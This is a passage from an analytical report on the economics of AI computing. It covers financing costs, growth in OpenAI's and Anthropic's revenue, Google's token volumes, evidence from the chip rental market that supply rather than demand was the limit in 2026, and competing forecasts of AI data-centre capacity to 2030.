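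Some cloud companies already find it harder to raise capital. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, described capital as the main bottleneck in building AI capacity. This and Epoch AI's finding can both be true, because borrowing rates vary widely. A project backed by Google or Broadcom borrows at around 6% to 8%, while CoreWeave, borrowing on its own credit, pays closer to 15%. On the New Carlisle figures, borrowing at 15% instead of 6% adds about $2.1 billion a year to the cost of one site.

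Guarantees make the lenders' repayment depend on the finances of a few large suppliers, but they also make installed chips more likely to stay in use if a developer fails, because Broadcom can find another tenant or buyer for the racks. Lenders release the money as racks arrive, so a default halfway through delivery would probably leave the later racks without funding.

### When more computing brings in more revenue

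A developer's revenue depends partly on its fleet of chips. More computing power lets the developer train better models and serve more people. Better models attract more paying customers, and the added revenue lets the developer sign contracts for still more computing power. According to Epoch AI's study, growth in computing has driven much of the progress in AI, and revenue growth makes lenders more willing to finance computing.

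The loop can continue even if revenue responds weakly to added computing power. Suppose that doubling a developer's computing power raises its revenue by only 41%, and that the developer always spends the same share of revenue on computing. If each dollar buys 49% more computing every year, the rate at which chips have been improving, the larger budget buys 1.41 × 1.49, or about 2.1, times as much computing the next year. If chips did not improve, the same revenue response would make computing power grow by 41% in the second year, 19% in the third and 9% in the fourth.

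Lenders speed up the loop by paying for capacity before the revenue exists. They also make it more fragile, because they respond to forecasts and can change their minds faster than customers do. Google's funding of Anthropic is linked to revenue more directly, since Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets. If Anthropic missed those targets, it could lose funding just when it had less of its own money to spend on computing. Its models might then improve more slowly, which could hold back revenue further.

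A second loop might not depend on customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that works, a developer could get much more out of the chips it already has.

The revenue loop weakens the case for treating paying demand as a fixed limit on the fleet, because how much customers are willing to pay depends partly on how much capacity the developer has built. A developer that builds ahead of demand may create some of that demand. If it builds cautiously, it may have too little capacity to train a better model or serve new customers, and the resulting low demand may then seem to justify its caution. The developer still needs customers to pay eventually.

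## Growth in AI use, revenue and paid adoption since 2023

Developers that order capacity years ahead are betting that customers will keep paying more, as they have so far. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2025. Other measures of AI use have grown at different rates, and some include a lot of unpaid use.

### Google's token counts

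Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024, about 480 trillion a year later, and more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* and *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* give further figures for 2025.

Google also reports traffic through its API, which lets customers' own software use its models. Google (2025) put this traffic at 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. It had risen to nearly 32 billion a year later, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

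| Date | All Google products (trillion tokens a month) | API only (billion tokens a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 9.7 | |
| May 2025 | 480 | |
| June 2025 | 980 | |
| October 2025 | 1,300 | 7 |
| May 2026 | 3,200 | 19 |
| October 2026 | | nearly 32 |

The token total grew about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, but it doubled in the first month and then grew 3.3-fold over the next eleven. The number of requests probably didn't double in June 2025. The Decoder suggests that much of the increase came from reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. By one measurement, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. At that ratio, moving 6% of requests from the old version to the new one would nearly double the total (0.94 + 0.06 × 17 = 1.96), even with no extra requests.

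Google also puts AI into products whose users didn't ask for it. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, according to eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026). Most of them had presumably just typed in a search. Google can earn advertising money from those searches without users choosing to pay for AI.

The totals are for tokens "processed", which most likely includes both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Agents may read far more than they write, because they may reread their whole history at every step. For example, an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of files and writes 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps writes 50,000 tokens in all. If it rereads everything at each step, it reads about 1.7 million. Operators can make rereading much cheaper by storing intermediate results, so their costs don't rise in proportion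 to the tokens processed.

API traffic is a better guide to paying demand, since customers generally pay for it by the token. Google's API traffic was 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, or about 820 trillion a month. That is roughly a quarter of Google's total, if the total includes API traffic. By October 2026, API traffic had reached a rate of about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, more than all of Google's products were processing a year earlier. Over 375 of Google's cloud customers each used more than a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026.

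### Why revenue grows more slowly than tokens

Revenue from tokens is the number sold times the average price. Google's API users bought 4.6 times as many tokens over the year to October 2026. If the average price halved over the same period, revenue from those tokens grew only 2.3-fold. Google doesn't publish its API revenue. Revenue from its whole cloud business grew 103% over the year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But that figure includes storage, ordinary computing and chips rented to other AI developers, so dividing it by API tokens wouldn't give a meaningful price per token.

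Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from Anthropic's filings that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, or 47%. With the same usage and no reductions or discounts, it would have risen by about 52%.

The average price can also fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no developer changes its price list. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra on a set of software tasks for about a fifth of the cost per task. A customer who switched would pay about a fifth as much for the same work, and would have to use the new model for about five times as much work for OpenAI to earn the same revenue.

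Revenue can rise when prices fall. If halving the price triples usage, revenue rises by half. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery partly to price cuts, along with better models and more work on agents.

Revenue and token use both matter for the demand argument. Revenue limits how much developers can spend on chips. Token use is a closer measure of how much work the AI copies are doing, though a reasoning model may use many more tokens on the same task. If prices fall because models have become cheaper to run, the number of copies can grow much faster than revenue.

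### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

The most common revenue figure for AI developers is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic so that customers switching between the two aren't mistaken for market growth. It reports that the total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew 3.5-fold in under eight months, from $30 billion to $105 billion in August 2026.

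The table adds figures from Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, Ehsan's (2026) *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, and Anthropic announcements collected by Willison (2026). OpenAI's figure for the end of 2023 is calculated backward from its threefold growth in 2024. Anthropic's figure was much smaller at that time.

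| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $2 billion | |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| April 2026 | | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | | $47 billion |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| September 2026 | almost $50 billion | about $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | | $81 billion |

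Coding agents account for much of the jump in early 2026. You and Bye consider whether that was a one-time spurt, like the one after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold and then threefold the next year. They distinguish between growth from better models and growth from more people using existing models. Growth from new users usually slows after a few years, but growth from better models can continue for as long as models improve, if each improvement opens up new kinds of work.

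Run rates suit a company that is growing quickly, but a single good month can inflate them. Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding 13 times its usage fees from the last 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription fees. An extra $100 million in usage fees over those four weeks adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, whether or not that extra usage continues. Ehsan notes that the total can also include money from customers Anthropic later finds were violating its usage policies.

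Booked revenue, the amount a company records in its accounts for a past period, lags run rate but is more reliable. Anthropic booked nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, about half its run rate at the end of that year, because most of the growth came late. Its quarterly figures below come from its filings, with the first quarter of 2026 calculated by subtraction. OpenAI isn't a public company, so its figures come from what it has told investors, with the two earliest worked back from reported growth rates.

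| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue growth slowed from about 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47%, while OpenAI's rose from 17% to nearly 50%. At 48% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year, faster than the two companies' run rates grew in 2025. These totals show no sign of disappointing revenue, although Anthropic warns in its filing that its run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

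### Why press figures conflict

Within about two months, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at $40 billion, $70 billion and $50 billion. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the run rate passed $40 billion in August and was almost $50 billion in September.

The $70 billion figure that *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported on September 29 used a different method. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) later explained that OpenAI had adjusted its revenue to make it comparable with Anthropic's. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow US accounting rules.

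This difference alone seems unlikely to account for $20 billion. Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to Reuters' analysis. If OpenAI's partners kept the same percentage, a $20 billion share would imply $125 billion in sales through partners, far more than OpenAI's total revenue under either method. So its partners must keep much more, or the adjustment must have included something else. Reuters describes OpenAI as leaving out all sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, which would explain a larger gap. Its source called the comparison the main reason, so there may have been others.

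OpenAI also expects a run rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026). But its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion supports the lower figures. Four times that amount is $40 billion, about what one would expect if the run rate passed $40 billion mid-quarter and neared $50 billion by the end.

The same adjustment can be made in reverse for Anthropic. About half its revenue in 2025 came through cloud partners, so removing their 16% cut would lower the total by about 8%. If that split still held in September 2026, Anthropic's $71 billion run rate would be about $65 billion after the partners' cut, well ahead of OpenAI's $50 billion. On Anthropic's own method, which includes the partners' cut, the two companies were almost level. Figures that include the cut are closer to what customers pay for AI, but adding them to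 the cloud companies' revenue would count some of the same money twice.

Reports that Anthropic's run rate had passed $100 billion in September don't fit its filing, which implies about $71 billion at the end of that month and gives $81 billion at the end of October. The $100 billion figure may have started as a forecast, since Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach it by the end of the year. It is also close to You and Bye's total for both companies. To reach $100 billion by the end of December, Anthropic's run rate would have to grow about 11% a month after October. It grew 14% in October, but only about 9% over August and September together.

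Booked revenue supports the filing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion. That is between the run rates of $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion at the end of September, about where a quarterly average should be.

None of these figures shows that customers cover the full cost of what they use. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, spending roughly $2 for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. Much of OpenAI's spending could be on research and training for future models, and the company may still make money on each request it serves. But revenue would probably be lower if prices had to cover all costs.

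### Who pays

OpenAI had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026 and said in October that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, so about one user in twelve was paying. The paying share rose slightly during the quarter, as the company added about 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones. Free users also bring in some money through advertising, which reached a run rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after ChatGPT began showing ads.

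Businesses are a smaller group than consumers but contribute more to revenue growth. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's business revenue doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue rose 20%, and that each now brings in about half the total. Those figures imply that business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and consumer revenue from $4.2 billion to $5 billion. About three-quarters of the growth therefore came from businesses, in a quarter when OpenAI also gained more than 200 million users.

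Estimates of business adoption vary widely with the firms they cover. In the US Census Bureau's survey, just under 10% of firms said in mid-2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4% in autumn 2023. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten workers used AI in 2025, up from 8% in 2023. Purchase records from Ramp, an American corporate card provider, show that about 45% of its customers were paying for AI in late 2025. Those customers are more likely than the average firm to be young technology companies, so Ramp's rate is too high for the economy as a whole. The official surveys cover ordinary businesses better, but they count a firm that uses a free chatbot once a week the same as one that spends millions. These rates are about a year old, and revenue figures suggest that spending has grown a great deal since then.

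Anthropic's counts of large customers are more informative about spending. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. EconoTimes reports that more than 1,900 customers brought in at least $1 million each, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. In June, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported that more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year.

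The number of $100,000 customers grew about 12.5-fold, almost exactly as fast as Anthropic's quarterly revenue. These figures don't show whether revenue growth came from new customers or from larger bills, because an existing customer whose bill rose from $50,000 to $500,000 also joins the count.

These figures also don't show how concentrated the revenue is. If each of the 11,900 customers spent only the minimum for its tier, they would have paid about $5.2 billion in total. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, so either many large customers spend far above the minimum or smaller customers account for much of the revenue. Concentration matters to the demand argument's second premise, that a very large fleet needs wide use of AI across the economy. Thousands of companies now pay Anthropic substantial amounts, which is some evidence for the premise. But a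 few hundred of them could still provide most of the revenue, and many could be software firms that resell the models inside their own products.

### Which measures track paying demand best

The table ranks the measures by how closely they follow what customers pay, starting with the best.

| Measure | Recent figure | Recent growth | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue | $27.0 billion in a quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic | About fivefold in a year | Prices may not cover all costs |
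| Run rate | $81 billion, Anthropic | Ninefold in ten months | One strong month can inflate it |
| Large customers | 11,900 at Anthropic | 12.5-fold in a year | Hides how much each customer spends |
| API tokens | Nearly 32 billion a minute, Google | 4.6-fold in a year | Price per token varies and tends to fall |
| Paying users | Nearly 100 million, OpenAI | Over a quarter in three months | Misses most spending by businesses |
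| Business adoption | 20% of EU firms in 2025 | 2.5-fold in two years | Counts light and free use |
| All users | 1.2 billion a week, ChatGPT | About a fifth in three months | Most pay nothing |
| Tokens across all products | 3.2 quadrillion a month, Google | Sevenfold in a year | Includes AI that users didn't ask for |

The number of API tokens processed may be the best public guide to how much work models are doing for paying customers, and so to how many copies those customers are using. It is a poor substitute for revenue, because prices can fall while volume rises. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold while its cloud revenue doubled. Forecasting the number of copies from cloud revenue would probably have given far too low a figure.

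## Whether buyers or suppliers limit growth in 2026

Revenue alone can't show whether a shortage of paying customers or a shortage of chips to serve them kept OpenAI and Anthropic from growing even faster. The demand argument implies that customers are the limit, and the market for rented chips offers several ways to check this.

### How to tell a shortage of customers from a shortage of chips

Chip rents fall when owners of idle chips compete for scarce customers, and rise when customers bid against one another for scarce chips. Other measures should move too, although each can mislead.

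| Measure | If customers are scarce | If chips are scarce | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | Fall, fastest for older chips | Rise, even for older chips | Costlier parts for new chips also push up rents |
| Utilization | Falls | Stays near 100% | A customer can rent a chip and barely use it |
| Waiting lists | Short | Long | Buyers may join several lists at once |
| Contract renewals | Customers leave or win lower prices | Customers stay, or others pay more to replace them | The old price may have been unusually low |
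| Idle capacity | Working chips have no tenants | Chips wait for power or buildings | A simple count of unused chips mixes the two |

Rents on older chips are especially informative because they should normally fall as new chips improve. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, as it has recently, the owner of a four-year-old chip would have to cut the rent to about a fifth of its original level to match the price of new computing power (1 ÷ 1.49⁴ ≈ 0.20). At the slower long-run rate, the rent would have to fall to about a third. So even an unchanged rent on an old chip would suggest that new ones are hard to get.

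### Rents and renewals

*Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020 and 2022, had risen 30% to 50% in a single quarter. Three months before Intrator's November statement, Fortune (2026) quoted him calling near-term capacity "effectively sold out".

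The increase extends beyond CoreWeave. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of disclosures by 42 companies up to late August, found that one-year contracts for H100s cost about 38% more than at their low point in October 2025. Rents had been falling until then, so by this measure the shortage is only about a year old.

Oracle gave similar figures for the quarter from June to August. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips, and that capacity up for renewal went for 20% more than under the previous contracts. Most of those chips were at least four years old. The 97.9% is probably the share of chips that customers have rented, since chips serving AI models run well below their rated speeds even when they are busy. The 20% increase is hard to interpret without knowing when customers signed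 the earlier contracts, because almost any new price would look high compared with one from October 2025.

In the previous quarter, Oracle mostly kept its larger customers and lost many smaller ones. According to MarketBeat, 59 customers had contracts for 35,000 chips coming up for renewal. Only 49% of the customers renewed, but they held 92% of the chips. They averaged about 1,100 chips each, compared with about 90 for each customer that left. Oracle resold most of the chips the smaller customers gave up. Those customers may have left because they no longer needed the chips or couldn't afford them, but demand from larger buyers more than made up for the loss.

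The clearest evidence of a supply limit comes from memory, which every AI chip needs. The survey of 42 companies reports that contract prices for DRAM, the standard type, rose by more than 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and about 60% in the second, so they roughly tripled in six months. Yet Micron, one of the three main producers, increased its volume by only a few percent. Prices would not have tripled if demand were weak, and a company with spare capacity would have sold much more at those prices. The memory shortage also helps explain the rents on old chips, because customers who can't get or afford new chips compete for the ones already running.

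### What companies put in their filings

Thirty of the 42 companies in the survey reported a shortage of supply or capacity, but only five (Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Dell and HP Enterprise) did so in a filing rather than just on a call with investors. Lawyers review filings closely, so a shortage reported in one is better evidence than an executive's remark. In their filings, Nvidia cited "certain supply constraints" and AMD described an industry-wide memory shortage.

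Most of the best-known claims come from earnings calls. Oracle (2026) reports in its results announcement that demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply and that it delivered 850 megawatts of new capacity in the quarter. The announcement doesn't include the 97.9% utilization or the 20% premium. CoreWeave also said on a call that it was largely sold out, though its published results fit that account. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 168% over the year, to $3.66 billion, and that it raised its forecast for 2026.

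Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the company was still "supply constrained". Google was also renting capacity from other companies as a stopgap, which it would have had little reason to do if its own chips were idle. In the following quarter, its capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion, $9.1 billion more than the cash its business brought in (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). This spending is consistent with a shortage, but it is weaker evidence than the renting because Google would have ordered much of the equipment earlier.

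### Late buildings and missing power

Some of the shortage is in buildings and electricity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in autumn 2026 that delays at neoclouds had kept the company's AI spending below plan, and Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) gives likely causes, based on satellite images and an analysis by the research firm Aterio. In Texas, one building belonging to the neocloud IREN still had no backup generators or cooling equipment in late October. In New Jersey, about 140 megawatts that the neocloud Nebius had promised Microsoft may slip into 2027, because the site's developer had trouble getting permits, first for generators and then for fuel cells. Microsoft also reduced a deal with a third supplier, Nscale, because of power delays.

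Microsoft's spending alone could have made this look like weak demand. One way to tell postponed spending from weak demand is to see whether the spending comes back. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025, CoreWeave cut its capital spending forecast for the year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, while predicting that its 2026 spending would more than double. CoreWeave now expects to spend $37–39 billion in 2026, about three times the reduced forecast, so the 2025 spending looks postponed rather than canceled.

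Estimates of how much capacity is late vary widely. ServerNews reports that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity planned for 2026 may arrive in 2027 or later. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute a similar claim. Over six months, their forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and their forecast of what others would build to lease out had changed by less than 5%. They argue that the higher estimates count announcements by inexperienced developers who often had no permits, power or equipment on order.

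The lower figures are more convincing for the large companies. Microsoft's $5 billion cut is less than 4% of the $140.6 billion it spent in the year to June. But Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June, before the autumn's delays, and they sell the forecasts they are defending. They also document long delays at serious projects. Oracle expected to hand over a New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect its first power in 2029. The project had trouble with emissions permits for its planned gas turbines, so it switched to fuel cells. These also need gas, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross state land. A federal regulator then opened a full review of the route.

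Power may become the tighter limit after 2026. In the survey of 42 companies, the median time between requesting a grid connection and using it is 61 months. No new capacity for the high-speed memory in AI chips will arrive before 2027, but the survey forecasts that the shortage of chip packaging will ease in 2027. In the autumn, Intel said that a lack of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

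### Interested sellers and a few large buyers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that benefit when investors and customers believe chips are scarce. A cloud company that is "sold out" looks like a safer borrower, and its customers may sign sooner and pay more. Some of the scarcity is also deliberate. Nebius said in August that it could sell all its 2027 capacity on current terms but was choosing not to, presumably because it expected better terms later.

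Buyers have less reason to exaggerate. Expensive short-term capacity, which made up about half of Anthropic's computing bill, helped push the company into a loss in the third quarter. Customers have also paid suppliers in advance, and these payments are much better evidence than statements on calls. Oracle's capital spending from June to August was $28.45 billion, or $17.97 billion after customer prepayments. CoreWeave expects to receive about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

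Backlogs, the contracted revenue that a company has yet to earn, are weaker evidence of present demand. CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog equals about nine years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Only 12% of Oracle's $638 billion backlog in June was due to become revenue within a year.

A few AI developers also account for much of the backlog. Microsoft, Oracle, Google's parent company Alphabet and Amazon together reported about $2.33 trillion in backlogs in mid-2026. OpenAI had committed to about $750 billion of computing through 2030, and Anthropic has since disclosed at least $276 billion of commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If the backlogs included all of these commitments, the two developers would account for about 44% of the total. The real share is probably lower, since OpenAI also buys from companies such as CoreWeave, and Anthropic may have signed some of its contracts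 after the backlogs were reported. Three customers provide 72% of CoreWeave's revenue.

So the rental market mainly reflects demand from AI developers, who pay partly with investors' money and use some of the chips for research. Chips can therefore be scarce even when there is too little paying demand. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, and if it had to cover all its costs from customers, it might lose enough of them to leave some of its chips unused.

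Anthropic is a better test because its third-quarter revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs, including research and the expensive short-term capacity. Some of that capacity may have gone to research. But Anthropic's customers cover nearly all its costs and it still has to rent extra chips at high prices, so it is probably short of chips rather than customers.

### This quarter's limit and later years' orders

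The evidence from 2026 counts strongly against the claim that paying demand is the tightest limit on the fleet this quarter. Rents on old chips are rising, almost nothing at Oracle is idle, and building delays are holding back spending that Microsoft wanted to make. The claim about this quarter is easy to confuse with the claim that expected demand decides how much companies order for later years.

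Expected demand still affects later orders. Chip makers, memory makers and builders can deliver only what they prepared for years ago, so today's shortage partly reflects forecasts that were too low. Companies are now ordering on much higher forecasts. Nvidia's binding commitments to its own suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion, with some running past 2031. Comfort Systems, which builds parts of data centers, is expanding its factories for existing orders "rather than speculative demand".

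Lenders have become more cautious even though chips remain scarce. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that CoreWeave expects most of its 2027 capital to come from customer prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. In August, neoclouds together had $45–50 billion in cash and available credit but had contracted to do $165–175 billion of construction. Some investors have also cut their long-range forecasts of data center spending. A company can therefore have sold all its capacity through 2027 and still struggle to finance the capacity it wants to open in 2028.

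A shortage can lead buyers to order more than they expect to need. A buyer that needs 100 chips and expects suppliers to fill 80% of its order has reason to ask for 125. Requests for electricity seem to be heavily padded too. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of that phantom demand from data centers. When a shortage eases, buyers may cancel padded orders even if their real needs haven't changed.

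The shortage also means that disappointing revenue could reduce demand without reducing the number of chips installed. If developers want 130 units of new computing power and suppliers can deliver only 100, demand could fall by 23% before suppliers installed fewer chips. The first effects would be lower rents and shorter waiting lists. Orders for later years could fall much sooner than installations.

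## High and low forecasts of AI computing to 2030

Existing contracts largely determine how many chips companies will install in 2027, but the number in use in 2030 depends on orders that nobody has placed yet. Forecasts for 2030 are based on very different assumptions about revenue.

Forecasts for 2030 are hard to compare because they count different things. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the chip industry, expects buyers to spend $923 billion that year on accelerators, the chips that do the computing. Gartner, a business research firm, expects capital spending on AI to approach $2 trillion, according to Hong (2026) in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*. Dell'Oro, a market research firm, forecasts capital spending of more than $3 trillion by 2030 for all data centers, according to TelecomTV's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass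 $3tn by 2030*. The bank Citi forecasts $3.8 trillion for everything related to AI, according to Software Strategies Blog.

The forecasts also change quickly. Dell'Oro's figure for 2030 was $1.7 trillion earlier in 2026, according to Fibre Systems' *Data centre capex to hit $1.7tn by 2030*, so the firm nearly doubled it within months.

Gigawatts are a rough common measure. The New Carlisle site cost about $32 billion per gigawatt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the neocloud Nebius needs roughly $250 billion for 5 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Watts per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat, so these costs are a reasonable guide to later years. At these costs, a trillion dollars of total spending buys 20 to 31 gigawatts.

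### Forecasts that extend trends in supply

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, assumes that recent trends continue unless there is an obvious reason for them to stop. Installed computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold over five years. That growth would turn the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 into about 1.3 billion by the end of 2030. On Karnofsky's assumption about how much computation a copy needs, this hardware could run about 25 billion copies at once if it did nothing else.

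The forecast depends on AI developers' revenue continuing to triple every year and passing hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

Its growth rates have been more accurate than its absolute figures. It forecast that AI data centers would use 1% to 2% of the world's electricity by 2030, or perhaps a little more. World electricity use averages roughly 3,500 gigawatts, so this comes to about 40 to 70 gigawatts. By the start of 2026, AI data centers already had about 30 gigawatts of capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI.

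Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031. It has growth slowing from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold, whereas five years at 2.2-fold would produce about 1,500 gigawatts. It attributes the slowdown to limited supply, mainly of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits on chips. There should be around 700 of these machines by 2031, and if they made only AI chips from 2026 onward, they could supply 780 to 870 gigawatts. The forecast is less than half of that, which allows for other uses of the machines and for shortages of memory and packaging. It draws on an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project of 435 gigawatts by 2030.

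The two high forecasts nearly agree. If chips become 33% to 40% more efficient each year, 12 times the electrical power gives about 50 to 65 times the computing capacity.

Europe 2031 doesn't state how much revenue it assumes, but a fleet of that size would need about $5.4 trillion a year. This estimate uses Anthropic's recent ratio of computing costs to revenue, at which a 1.1-gigawatt site needs about $16 billion of yearly revenue, and scales it up to 370 gigawatts. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Revenue would have to grow 27-fold by the end of 2030, or a little more than double every year. The true requirement is lower, because companies such as Meta use some of their chips to improve advertising and other existing businesses.

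If the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled every year, it would grow from $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $7.3 trillion five years later, which is more than the high forecasts require. The high forecasts are therefore consistent with each other only if revenue keeps growing at close to its recent rate until AI developers earn trillions of dollars a year.

### Forecasts that start from revenue

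Gartner (2026) calculates that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Dina (2026) reports in *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* that Gartner expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion. If spending continues at its current pace, owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets by the end of 2030, recording in their accounts that the assets can no longer earn back their cost.

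The gap exists partly because many companies that sell AI own few chips. Dina reports that less than half of AI revenue will go to providers that own significant infrastructure. Hong puts total AI revenue at $4.4 trillion and says no more than 30% of it will count against the underlying investment. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is about $1.3 trillion, so either the percentage refers to something narrower than that total or the gap is even wider than Gartner's headline figure.

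The test is also strict. Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, only $1 trillion less than the revenue the test requires. So Gartner seems to expect equipment bought in 2030 to pay for itself almost immediately, although a chip with a five-year life would keep earning revenue until 2035. Gartner says the 12% return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest. A two-year delay would still hurt companies that have borrowed heavily, and Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030.

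Gartner forecasts a large fleet. It expects nearly $1 trillion of spending in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030, enough for roughly 140 to 220 gigawatts on top of the existing 30. East & Partners' *Rapid AI Adoption Lifts Citigroup Capex and Revenue Forecasts* (2026) gives Citi's totals for 2026 to 2030 as $8.9 trillion of capital spending, which is more than Gartner expects, and $3.3 trillion of AI revenue, which is slightly less. Yet Citi described the fall in hyperscalers' shares as an opportunity to invest, while Gartner warned of write-downs. They seem to disagree more about how long investors can wait than about how much customers will pay by 2030.

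Citi's total also implies much slower growth than the high forecasts require. If AI revenue is $200 billion in 2026 and grows at a steady rate, it must grow about 62% a year to total $3.3 trillion over five years, reaching about $1.4 trillion in 2030. In August 2025, Citi's *AI* (2025) forecast a lower figure for 2030, $780 billion.

In his June 2026 newsletter essay *The AI Industry Is Losing*, Ed Zitron argues that hyperscalers need at least $2 trillion of new revenue by 2030 and won't get it. He writes that demand for large amounts of computing barely exists outside OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on hyperscalers' money. He calculates that $1 trillion of Nvidia's chips would fill about 40 gigawatts of data centers and require customers to spend $435 billion a year on computing. He found only about $100 billion, nearly all from those two developers. He thinks the shortfall hasn't shown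 yet because data centers take 18 to 34 months to finish.

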